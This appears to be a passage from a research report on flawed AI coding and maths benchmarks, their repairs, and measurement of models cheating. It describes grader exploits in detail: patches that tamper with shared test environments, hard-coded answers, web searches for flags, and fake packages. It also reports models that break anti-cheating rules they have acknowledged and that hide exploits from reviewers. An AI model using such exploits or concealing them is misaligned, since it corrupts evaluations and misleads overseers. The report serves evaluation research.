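The arithmetic is the same as for a judging model that makes mistakes, except that the errors come from the tasks. Suppose a system solves 70% of the tasks, with *f* at 20% and *g* at 10%. Its score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. If a repair reduces *f* to 2% and *g* to 1%, the score rises to 69% with no change in ability. Fixing only the false fails would raise it to almost 72%, and fixing only the false passes would lower it to 56%.

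The same repair affects a weaker system differently:

| True solve rate | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 59% | 69% |
| 20% | 24% | 20% |

The weaker system loses points because it produces many wrong solutions and few correct ones, so the faulty tests wrongly accepted more of its solutions than they wrongly rejected. With these error rates, the repair raises the score of any system that solves more than a third of the tasks and lowers the score of any system that solves fewer. It also widens the gap between the two systems from 35 points to 48.5, close to the true difference of 50.

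A test that rejects correct solutions does little harm while hardly any system produces one, which helps explain why some faults go unnoticed until systems become good. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which corrects 15 task errors in the benchmark CORE-Bench, makes a similar observation.

### OpenAI's two audits

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI judged 59.4% of 138 tasks seriously flawed. It audited only tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour missing from the description, as in the SymPy task. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

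OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that figure as a share of the whole benchmark. The audit covered tasks that models often fail, and flawed tasks are more common among these because a test that rejects correct solutions makes a task look hard. The roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, though the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

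Those 362 tasks probably contain few serious false fails, since o3 solved them consistently. But they could easily contain false passes, because a weak test is one reason a model might pass every time. An audit of failures therefore tends to find faults that lower scores and miss those that raise them. Wang and colleagues found false passes on Verified by examining successful patches instead.

In July 2026, OpenAI published its audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter examined the descriptions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of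 the tasks are broken. Both counts could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests. The agents judged them the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. Without those tasks, the shares judged faulty fall to 23.3% and 24.7%. Both are close to the top of the range in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post that describes an audit of the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

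### Passing a test with a hidden requirement

Some systems must be passing Pro tasks that OpenAI considers unfair, because OpenAI mentions a score of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no system could score above 70%. Some of that 30% have weak tests, which make a task easier to pass, but 23% to 25% of the tasks have other faults. If only those were impossible, the maximum would still be about 77%.

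A system may guess the name that a test expects by luck. It may also infer the name from similar functions elsewhere in the project, in which case the auditors were too quick to call the requirement hidden. The system could also have found the published fix during the run or remembered it from training.

The more of these tests a model passes, the more likely it is that the model remembers the fixes. Suppose a model with no memory of the fix meets a hidden requirement 5% of the time, while one that remembers it does so 90% of the time (both numbers are invented). One pass would be 18 times as likely with memory as without it. On 82 such tasks, a model without memory would pass about four. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. Some of those tasks may have been easier than the reviewers thought, but luck alone is unlikely to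 explain 31 passes.

GPT-5.2's recall of the `edit_only` parameter is more direct evidence of memorization. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced specific details of tasks or fixes. A second judging model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed those details in its questions. These results show that the models remembered some of the material, but not that memory decided the result on any particular task.

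An evaluator could also check which models remembered the required name by running several on both the original description and a repaired one that states it. Models that didn't know the name should improve on the repaired version, while those that remembered it have little to gain.

### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and produced SWE-Bench Pro V2. They work at Reflection AI and Scale AI, which made the original benchmark. Jeff Da, one of the two lead authors, also worked on the original. Deng and colleagues had described all the original tasks as human-verified, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro (Public Dataset)* lists three stages of human work, including a check that the tests were relevant and reliable.

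The repair began with fixes to 40 test environments. An automated audit then flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised those tasks' descriptions to match the tests. Two more audits followed. In one, an AI agent compared each task's description with its tests and reference solution, and a person reviewed the agent's findings. In the other, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 each attempted every task in two harnesses, and a judging model decided whether the system or the task caused each failure. These two audits flagged 200 tasks, including 39 that only the study of failed attempts found. A reviewer who reads the reference solution may not notice that the tests reject a reasonable alternative until a system writes one.

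Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags. They found no fault in 45 of the tasks, and 26 of the rejected flags were for a leaked solution. Dan and colleagues tested each changed description by blind re-implementation, in which a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text. They kept the change only if this solution passed the hidden tests. Another 340 tasks were edited in a final review, mostly to change how the tests ran.

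Altogether, they repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. The table counts each task once, under the fault its main edit addressed.

| Fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts tests | 10 | 5 |
| Leaked solution | 18 | 4 |
| Weak tests | 1 | 33 |
| Broken grader or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

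The 480 repaired or removed tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks. But 223 of them needed only changes to the grading files, for example to make a script run only the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. Many of these changes may have had no effect on grades. The first four rows of the table cover faults in the descriptions and tests. They add up to 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's 30%, although the two teams may have flagged different tasks.

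Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks with repaired descriptions, including 18 that every earlier configuration had failed. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. One task asks for a list of the applications on a Mac. When an application's name can't be read, the tests require the folder name without the ending `.app`. The original description omitted this rule, and systems returned `Sample.app` instead of `Sample`. After the rule was added, all five systems in the comparison solved the task.

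New models can't explain these results, because Opus 5 attempted the tasks both before and after the repair. Chance is unlikely to explain why every frontier system succeeded on 15 tasks that every configuration had failed, though it might explain a few of the successes. A system that failed all 15 tasks before the repair and passes them afterward gains 2.3 points on the 642-task benchmark.

The new descriptions might also have made some tasks too easy. Blind re-implementation can't detect this, because an engineer would succeed with a description that gave away the solution. To guard against this, the engineers had to describe the behaviour that the tests check, but not how the reference solution achieves it.

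Repairing the grader also raised scores. In 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, the old grader could not install the hidden tests because the agent had edited a file that the tests also needed to change. The new grader restores those files before installing the tests, and no run on V2 failed this way.

At least one frontier model solved each of the 642 tasks, which is good evidence that none is impossible but little evidence about false passes. Dan and colleagues found weak tests in 34 tasks, while OpenAI's engineers considered them the main fault in about 69. If the engineers were right, V2 could still contain dozens of tasks with weak tests, and Opus 5's score of 99.4% could include some incomplete patches. Independent researchers could check this by writing new tests for the saved patches, as Yu and colleagues did for SWE-bench Verified.

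### Changing the description or the tests

When a task's description and test disagree, changing either one can resolve the conflict. Dan and colleagues changed the description if it was incomplete or wrong, and removed the task if the test was wrong. They never changed a test to fit a description, and their engineers edited the tests of only one task, adding a check that made them stricter.

SWE-Bench Pro Verified is a separate repair of the same benchmark. Its developers refined 102 tasks, starting from public reports and outside audits rather than reviewing every task. They checked their changes by having models attempt the tasks, rather than asking an engineer to write a blind solution. This account comes from Dan and colleagues, who have an interest in presenting their own method as more careful.

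Blind re-implementation has a clear advantage for finding hidden requirements because an engineer who has never seen the task has to rely on the description, while a model may pass a badly described task by remembering the published fix. But one engineer's success doesn't prove that the description is clear to everyone, and the method is expensive. Trial runs with several models are cheaper and can reveal more of the ways a description might mislead.

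If a repair changes the task description but not the tests, a pass requires the same behaviour before and after the repair. However, the evaluator must run every system again, because the old patches were written for a different description. If a repair changes only the tests, the evaluator can re-grade the old patches, but a pass may require different behaviour than before.

Removing tasks with bad tests may also change the mix of tasks in the benchmark, for example if behaviour that is hard to test is also hard to program. Writing better tests would keep more of the original tasks, but the new tests could have faults of their own.

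### The correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of difficult mathematics problems written and checked by experts. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grader compares that answer with the stored one. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 123 problems in the easier set, Tiers 1–3, and 12 in the hardest, Tier 4. It also removed 5 problems from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4, which reduced the total from 350 to 338.

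Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores are higher and that the models rank in a similar order. The formula predicts both results if most of the errors caused false fails and affected every model. False passes were probably rare, because random guesses on these problems almost never succeed.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, gives GPT-5.5 about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. The two figures come from different sources, so other conditions may have changed. Faulty problems could also explain part of the rise. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems. If GPT-5.5 got none of those right, its 35% on the full set corresponds to about 57% on the 31 sound problems. Chance could produce the remaining gap of roughly 15 points on such small sets.

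Digital Applied also says that earlier human reviews had found faults in about one in 20 problems. The AI-assisted review found far more, but it could be biased if auditors focused on problems where strong models disagreed with the stored answer. They would then find many errors that had lowered those models' scores and few that had raised them. Human review of the flagged problems can prevent wrong corrections but won't find errors in problems that nobody flagged.

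### When a repaired benchmark is still the same

Whether an old score remains comparable depends on what the repair changed. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI could re-grade the saved answers, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five model configurations that had answered correctly. The other had an error in its statement, so the models had been solving a different problem and their old answers could not be used. Epoch AI reran the corrected problem for every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and only two configurations got it right.

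Removing tasks also changes the score, even if the result on every remaining task stays the same. Suppose a system passes 550 of 731 tasks, or 75%, and a repair then removes 89 tasks, 30 of which the system had passed. Its score becomes 520 out of 642, or 81%. A fair comparison would recalculate the old score using only the 642 remaining tasks.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 combines all these changes with a new network rule, so its scores can't be added to a chart of scores on the original. It arguably still tests the same skill, because it keeps most of the tasks and nearly all of their tests. Dan and colleagues did not individually repair 251 of the tasks. If a system's score on those tasks changes between versions, the cause must be the shared grader, the test conditions or chance, not a better task description.

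Evaluators need to know exactly which tasks changed to make comparisons like this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends reporting the share of tasks that remain after an audit, which is 88% for V2, and the number whose marks changed. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticises OpenAI for publishing the results of its two audits without saying which fault it found in each task. He wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. Without OpenAI's labels, other researchers can't calculate a system's score on the tasks OpenAI considered sound.

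## Passing without solving: attack studies and transcript reviews

Repairing faulty tasks, as Dan and colleagues did for SWE-Bench Pro, makes a benchmark fairer to systems that try to solve them. But a system may pass a task through an exploit, without solving it. Attack studies test whether this is possible, usually by telling an AI agent to look for an exploit. Transcript reviews estimate how often models use exploits in ordinary runs, without being told to. Attacks have succeeded on nearly every task of several popular benchmarks, while estimates of unprompted cheating on one cybersecurity benchmark range from 0.3% to 37%.

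### Attacks on whole benchmarks

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, carried out the best-known attacks. Its first report, in April 2026, covered eight agent benchmarks. According to a summary, *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks*, the team got near-perfect scores on all eight without solving a task. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) then automated the attacks with a tool called BenchJack and applied it to ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench.

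BenchJack directs a coding agent, Claude Code in these experiments, to attack a benchmark. The agent reads the benchmark's code and looks for places where the grader relies on something the tested system could influence. It then writes an attack that aims for the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The attack must run through the benchmark's official software and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. The agent still has a large advantage over a model taking the test, because it has studied the grader in advance and works only on the attack.

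The attacks got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, which combines several unrelated kinds of task. The attack there worked on the database tasks. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in total, which the team sorts into eight classes. In each class, the benchmark's designers had trusted something they shouldn't have. The last column counts the benchmarks where that class of flaw made the main attack possible, and some benchmarks count twice.

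| Flaw | Assumption that failed | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The system can't change the environment in which the grader runs. | 4 |
| Trust in untrusted output | The results that the grader reads are genuine. | 4 |
| Answers within reach | The system can't read the answer key. | 2 |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader never runs a submission as part of its own code. | 2 |
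| Loose text matching | Only a correct answer contains the expected words. | 1 |
| Gaps in the marking logic | A submission that makes the grader crash counts as a failure. | 1 |
| Unprotected judge prompts | The judging model won't follow instructions in the answer it marks. | 0 |
| Excessive permissions | The system won't use powers that the task doesn't require. | 0 |

On SWE-bench, for example, the hidden tests run in the same container as the system's patch, and the grader accepts the results reported there. The grader restores the official test files first, but other files in the patch can still affect the reported results. One flaw like this exposes every task, so the attack requires no knowledge of the individual bugs.

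At least one attack seems to go beyond what a model could do during a test. In an attack on WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, a stand-in program answered as both the agent and the judging model. A model under test normally has no control over the judge. WebArena was still vulnerable because it had other serious flaws, including answers that the agent could access.

The team also had a second agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original attacks, but BenchJack then found new ones, and the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, though attacks that BenchJack didn't find may still exist. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable after the first round. When the grader shares an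 environment with the system being tested, the two need to be separated, which a patch to the grader's code can't do.

### Attacks on individual tasks

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, gave their attackers less information. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to find shortcuts that would pass 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without solving them, but did not let the models see the grader's code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

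Many of these exploits worked because a check was too weak. One task was to write a script that diagnoses disks from their health data. An agent wrote a script that ignored the data and judged each disk by its file name, such as "healthy_ssd", and the grader accepted the script's reports.

An attacker sometimes solved the task honestly despite its instructions. A judging model therefore read the 4,848 passing runs and classified 75% as exploits. Zeng and colleagues checked the first 49 environments with a reported exploit by hand and found no false alarms. If those 49 were a random sample, the true share of false alarms could still be as high as 6%. They do not report a similar check of the runs classified as honest, so the judge may have missed some exploits.

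*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows how much the measured hackability of SWE-bench Verified depends on the attacker. For 49 of the benchmark's tasks, Rajan had models write patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the issue, and gave them the issue, the tests for the fix and the first 30 lines of the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 found an exploit for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. Without the excerpt from the reference solution, Sonnet 5.5's figure was 32.0%. BenchJack could attack nearly every task on the same benchmark because it targeted the grading environment as well as the tests.

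Rajan counts a passing patch as an exploit only if it behaves differently from the reference solution when both run on the same inputs. The check is needed because when Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference solution, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" turned out to be the reference solution. But a patch can behave differently without being wrong. With the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 found patches that differed on an input the issue describes for only 21.8% of the tasks.

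Rajan also attacked a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, the version that Dan and colleagues repaired, and found exploits for 23. One passing patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests. If the sample is representative, a determined attacker can pass the tests for about 150 of the 642 repaired tasks without solving the tasks.

Rajan describes an earlier dataset called Terminal Wrench, which has 3,632 exploit runs from 331 environments. Zeng and colleagues report the same number of runs from 409 environments. These are probably the same attacks with the environments counted differently, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent evidence.

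### From a possible exploit to a higher score

A vulnerable benchmark can still produce nearly correct scores if the systems tested rarely look for exploits. Let *u* be the share of tasks that have an exploit and that a system can't solve honestly. Let *a* be the chance that the system tries an exploit on such a task, and *s* the chance that it works. Exploits then add *u* × *a* × *s* to the score.

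Suppose every task has an exploit and a system can solve 60% of them honestly, so *u* is 40%. If it tries an exploit on 5% of the remaining tasks (*a*) and succeeds half the time, its score rises by one point (0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5). Attack studies can't estimate *a*, because an attacker told to cheat tries an exploit on every task. Training a model to maximise scores could raise *a*, so a benchmark that gave fair scores last year may not do so now.

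Rajan attacked DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and also reviewed ordinary runs. The attack found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%). Among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on the public leaderboard, Rajan confirmed 12 as wrong (0.9%). But the leaderboard check left out tasks Rajan had already fixed, so it probably missed those most open to exploits. It also counted a patch as wrong only if several AI reviews agreed.

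*TestJack* (2026) audits every passing run with new tests aimed at requirements the patch may have missed. According to Rajan, it rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE runs it checked and 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs across five benchmarks. Most of these false passes may come from honest mistakes that the original tests missed rather than from cheating.

Exploits do affect published scores, however. The developer of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. Wang, Li and colleagues report that the model copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the repositories' history.

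### Three cheating rates for Cybench

Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark on which NIST found a few downloaded solutions, consists of capture-the-flag challenges. In each one, the system has to break into a program or decode a message to find a hidden string, the flag. Three reviews of Cybench transcripts give very different cheating rates. The highest comes from *Every Model Cheats* (2026), by Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode. The paper also summarises the other two reviews, one by NIST and one by Stein, Brown and colleagues, known as the Meerkat study.

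| Review | Rate | Counted out of | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 0.3% | All logs | A success due to cheating |
| Meerkat | 3.4% (16 of 464) | Successful runs | A success through a published solution or overwritten tests |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 37.1% (78 of 210) | Successful runs | A success with any sign of cheating |

The denominator explains only a small part of the gap. Kouremetis and colleagues ran 22 models on 23 challenges, for 506 runs, without any instruction about cheating. The 78 successes that involved cheating are 15.4% of all runs, still about 50 times NIST's rate. Meerkat's 3.4% already has the same denominator as the 37.1%.

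Internet access probably matters more. Kouremetis and colleagues gave every model tools to search the web and read pages, while the models in NIST's tests got online through their coding tools. Of the 167 runs with a cheating attempt, 161 involved the web. The prompt did not forbid searching, so "attempted run-time answer retrieval" may describe these runs better than "cheating".

The studies also used different models. NIST found no downloaded solutions for nine of its eleven models, most of them older than those in the Dreadnode study. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the only model in both studies, did not cheat in either, but it solved almost nothing in Dreadnode's tests. The difference in models may therefore explain much of the gap, although one weak model is limited evidence.

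Finally, the reviewers counted different things. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search that named the challenge or the competition it came from, even if it found no solution. The Meerkat study counted a run only if the model had solved the challenge by cheating. NIST describes its figure as a lower bound. If a model searched for a solution, found nothing and then solved the challenge itself, the run would count towards the 37.1% but not towards the other two rates.

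Exploit rates vary as much between tasks as between studies. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which METR found exploits in 0.7% of runs on its general task suite and in over 30% on RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues quote the 30% figure without saying that it applies only to RE-Bench.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked on its own cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports five models and a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In Dreadnode's tests, the same model attempted to cheat on 56.5% of the challenges. AISI's tasks have clear rules about what is allowed, which may explain part of the difference.

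Some researchers plant shortcuts in tasks and watch whether models take them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks used exploits more often on harder versions. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a judge classified 57.1% of runs by seven agents as exploits. These experiments are good for comparing models because every model gets the same shortcuts, but the rates don't apply to benchmarks where shortcuts are rarer or harder to find.

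Readers of company reports usually can't tell how much cheating contributed to a cybersecurity score. Kouremetis and colleagues looked at the reports of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of the companies evaluate cybersecurity, and none of them says it checked those results for cheating.

### Prompts against cheating

Kouremetis and colleagues repeated their tests with two added instructions. The standard prompt told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions and said that the evaluation was monitored and that violations would mean automatic failure. The solve rate counts only passes without signs of cheating.

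| | No instruction | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes with cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

Both prompts clearly reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Even with the severe prompt, eight of the 22 models had at least one pass that involved cheating. Runs in which the model searched the web for answers fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which it looked for the flag in its own test environment rose from 15 to 20. In seven cases under the severe prompt, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

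Results with the standard prompt suggest that cheating raised the scores by less than the 15-point gap between the pass rate and the solve rate. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to cheating, but the solve rate treats every challenge on which a model cheated as one it could not have solved. METR made the same assumption for its lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. With the standard prompt, the number of clean passes rose from 130 to 174, while the total number of passes barely changed, from 205 to 204. These counts leave out one model whose runs with that prompt were invalid. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges without the instruction, cheating on 11 of them, and 20 with the standard prompt, all without cheating.

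So the models could solve many of these challenges without cheating but had taken the easier route. For the 21 models, the clean solve rate with the standard prompt was 36% and the original pass rate was 42%, so cheating probably added around 6 points or less, not 15. This estimate assumes that the prompt made models stop cheating, rather than hide it in ways the reviewers could easily have missed.

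The severe prompt may have hurt performance, perhaps because some models avoided legitimate searches to be safe. Opus 4.8 passed only 14 challenges with it, and total passes fell by 25 compared with the runs without an instruction. However, each model attempted each challenge only once per prompt, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four challenges out of 23. Opus 4.8's drop of six is larger, but one such drop among 22 models isn't very surprising.

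The same caution applies to claims that the prompts made some models cheat more. In a shorter web version of *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) says the prompts increased cheating in four models. The full paper, which has the better analysis, attributes such increases to chance.

Other experiments show that a prompt's effect varies widely. In *BAITBENCH*, telling agents to produce valid results reduced exploits by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted work they had recognised as invalid. Adding an instruction not to cheat to CTFusion, another capture-the-flag benchmark, lowered the pass rate by 29% in relative terms. A prompt that worked on one benchmark or model may not work on another.

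### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks that no system can pass honestly. This avoids having to decide whether a pass was honest, which is often hard. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, any pass means that the system took a shortcut that violates the specification.

If a task description says that a function must round 2.5 up to 3, but researchers change the test to expect 2, a system that follows the description will fail. A system that passes must have altered the test, written a special case for it or ignored the description. The pass rate on such tasks is therefore the cheating rate, which researchers can measure without interpreting transcripts.

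Unlike the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a task with a newly altered test has no published fix that a system could remember.

Stricter instructions reduced cheating on the impossible tasks from over 85% to as low as 1%. A drop this large suggests that many of the shortcuts came from uncertainty about what to do when the description and the test disagree. A programmer who finds such a conflict might reasonably assume that the test is right and the description is out of date. A shortcut is harder to defend under clear instructions to follow the description, or to stop and report the conflict, so the cheating rate under those instructions is better evidence of a willingness to cheat.

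Impossible tasks probably overstate how often a system would cheat on ordinary ones, because honest work can never succeed on them. Thaman's finding that exploits become more common on harder tasks supports this. Impossible tasks are most useful for comparing models and prompts, and for testing whether a detector catches exploits that the evaluator knows are there.

### Finding exploits in transcripts

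Reading a few transcripts is a poor way to find rare cheating. If 0.3% of logs contain it, a reviewer who reads 100 logs chosen at random has only a 26% chance of seeing a case, and would need to read about 1,000 for a 95% chance. NIST considered reading every transcript by hand infeasible and had language models review them.

These reviewers also miss cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues began with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and found that it overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. The average transcript in their study was longer than that. They added a program that searches every transcript for suspicious patterns, such as a web query containing the name of a hacking competition.

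The pattern search makes the opposite mistake. Reading a flag file is cheating on the agent's own machine, but it is the intended solution when it is part of an attack on the challenge server. The judge therefore reviewed each case where the two methods disagreed again, and a person decided those that remained unclear. Runs in which neither method found anything counted as clean without human review, so the solve rate still includes any exploit that both missed.

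Evaluators can't rely on a model to reveal its own cheating. AISI found that models did not reliably report it when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. In Thaman's experiments, models explicitly justified 72% of exploits in their reasoning, so a reviewer who looked only for such justifications would have missed the other 28%.

Running code is more reliable than asking a model to judge, when running code can settle the question. Rajan had a model decide whether new tests would block known exploits, then ran the tests. Of the 61 positive verdicts that could be checked this way, 30 were wrong. Some of those tests rejected the reference solution, and others still accepted the exploit.

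### Do-nothing agents and clean containers

An evaluator can find some flaws in a benchmark before testing any model. The simplest check is to submit an empty answer to every task, since any task that gives it credit has a faulty grader. Wang, Li and colleagues include this check in a list of 30 questions for benchmark designers. Dan and colleagues ran it on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the empty patch failed all 642 tasks and the reference solution passed them all.

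Passing this check is weak evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks, because Rajan found exploits for 23 of 100 tasks in the same set. A stronger version of the check uses a scripted agent that does no useful work but interferes with the test environment. Dan and colleagues ran such an agent on the benchmark's original harness. It changed none of the project's source code but altered a program the grader depended on, and it received full marks.

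To prevent this, Dan and colleagues save the system's changes to the project as a patch, apply it to a fresh copy in a clean container and run the tests there, so nothing the system changed outside the patch can affect the mark. They caught the fake software packages from Gemini, Opus 5 and Inkling this way.

Moving a patch to a clean container doesn't remove an exploit inside the patch. BenchJack's attack on SWE-bench, for example, would still work because the submission includes the file that affects the test report. Dan and colleagues therefore also inspect patches for signs of forgery, such as a large new folder that imitates another company's software.

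Zeng and colleagues measured how well separation works. They took 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, moved the grader to a separate environment and copied over only the system's expected outputs. They then had one AI agent look for remaining exploits and another repair them, for up to 15 rounds. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5's attacks succeeded at each stage.

| What the attacker knew | Original tasks | Separate grader | After repairs |
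|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation stopped most of the published exploits, which had relied on access to the grader's environment. It made almost no difference to an attacker who could read the grader's code and produce whatever output the checks would accept. Even after the repairs, this attacker succeeded in 63% of attempts. Most benchmark graders are public, so a model could see the code during training or find it online.

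Stricter graders can also reject honest work. One proposed repair accepted all 11 known solutions to a task but would have failed a new one, because it did not copy a file that the new solution needed. Zeng and colleagues screened out such repairs by having another agent attempt the task honestly after each change. With all their safeguards, Opus 5's honest success rate fell from 93.1% to 91.2%. Without them, it fell to 71.2%, so the repairs would have stopped false passes but also failed correct solutions.

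### Correcting a cheating rate for detector errors

Any detector will miss some cheating and flag some honest runs. Its sensitivity is the share of cheating runs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest runs that it leaves alone. The earlier formula for a judging model's mistakes applies here too. Rearranged, it gives the corrected cheating rate *c* from the share *r* of runs that the detector flags, and epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests:

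*c* = (*r* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 12% of runs. The corrected cheating rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or about 9%. Out of 1,000 runs, about 93 involve cheating, and the detector flags 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the 907 honest runs, so more than a third of its 120 flags are wrong. An evaluator who marked every flagged run as a failure would wrongly fail 45 honest runs and miss 18 that involved cheating.

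The correction can raise or lower a rate. With the same invented error rates, Dreadnode's 33.0% for runs without an instruction would become 37%, and its 8.5% for the severe prompt would become 5%, so the prompt would look more effective than it does in the uncorrected figures. Nobody can make this correction for the real data, because Kouremetis and colleagues did not measure the error rates of their full review process. Those rates might also differ between prompts, for example if a prompt that mentions monitoring leads a model to cheat in ways that are harder to spot.

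Specificity matters most when cheating is rare. A detector with 95% specificity would flag 5% of runs even if no model cheated, so it could not measure a rate like NIST's 0.3% without a person checking the flags. If the detector flags fewer runs than its assumed false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number, which means either the assumed specificity is too low or the detector raised unusually few flags by chance.

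To estimate the error rates, an evaluator needs runs already known to be cheating or honest. The cheating runs can come from passes on impossible tasks, and the honest ones from transcripts that several people have read closely. Small samples make the estimates imprecise. If the 95% specificity comes from only 100 honest runs, the true value could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. With 12% of runs flagged and 80% sensitivity, the corrected cheating rate would then be between about 1% and 13%.

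## Retesting on new and private questions

A transcript can show that a system searched for an answer, but it rarely shows whether the model memorized it during training. An evaluator can check for memorization by giving the same model new questions that test the same skill. If its score drops sharply, something about the old questions probably helped it, unless the new ones are harder.

### Score inflation in school tests

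Education researchers have long used this method to check whether rising test scores mean that children have learned more. When a test has consequences for schools or pupils, teachers have a reason to prepare for that particular test. Education Week (2008) describes an example that the education researcher Daniel Koretz uses. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores in Kentucky rose sharply on the state's test but fell slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a separate national test. Better readers should have done better on both, so Koretz concluded that the state gains were "bogus". In Texas in the 1990s, minority students made large gains on the state test but much smaller ones on NAEP.

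*Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* defines test score inflation as larger gains on high-stakes exams than on low-stakes tests, and finds considerable inflation in several states. The definition does not specify what causes the difference.

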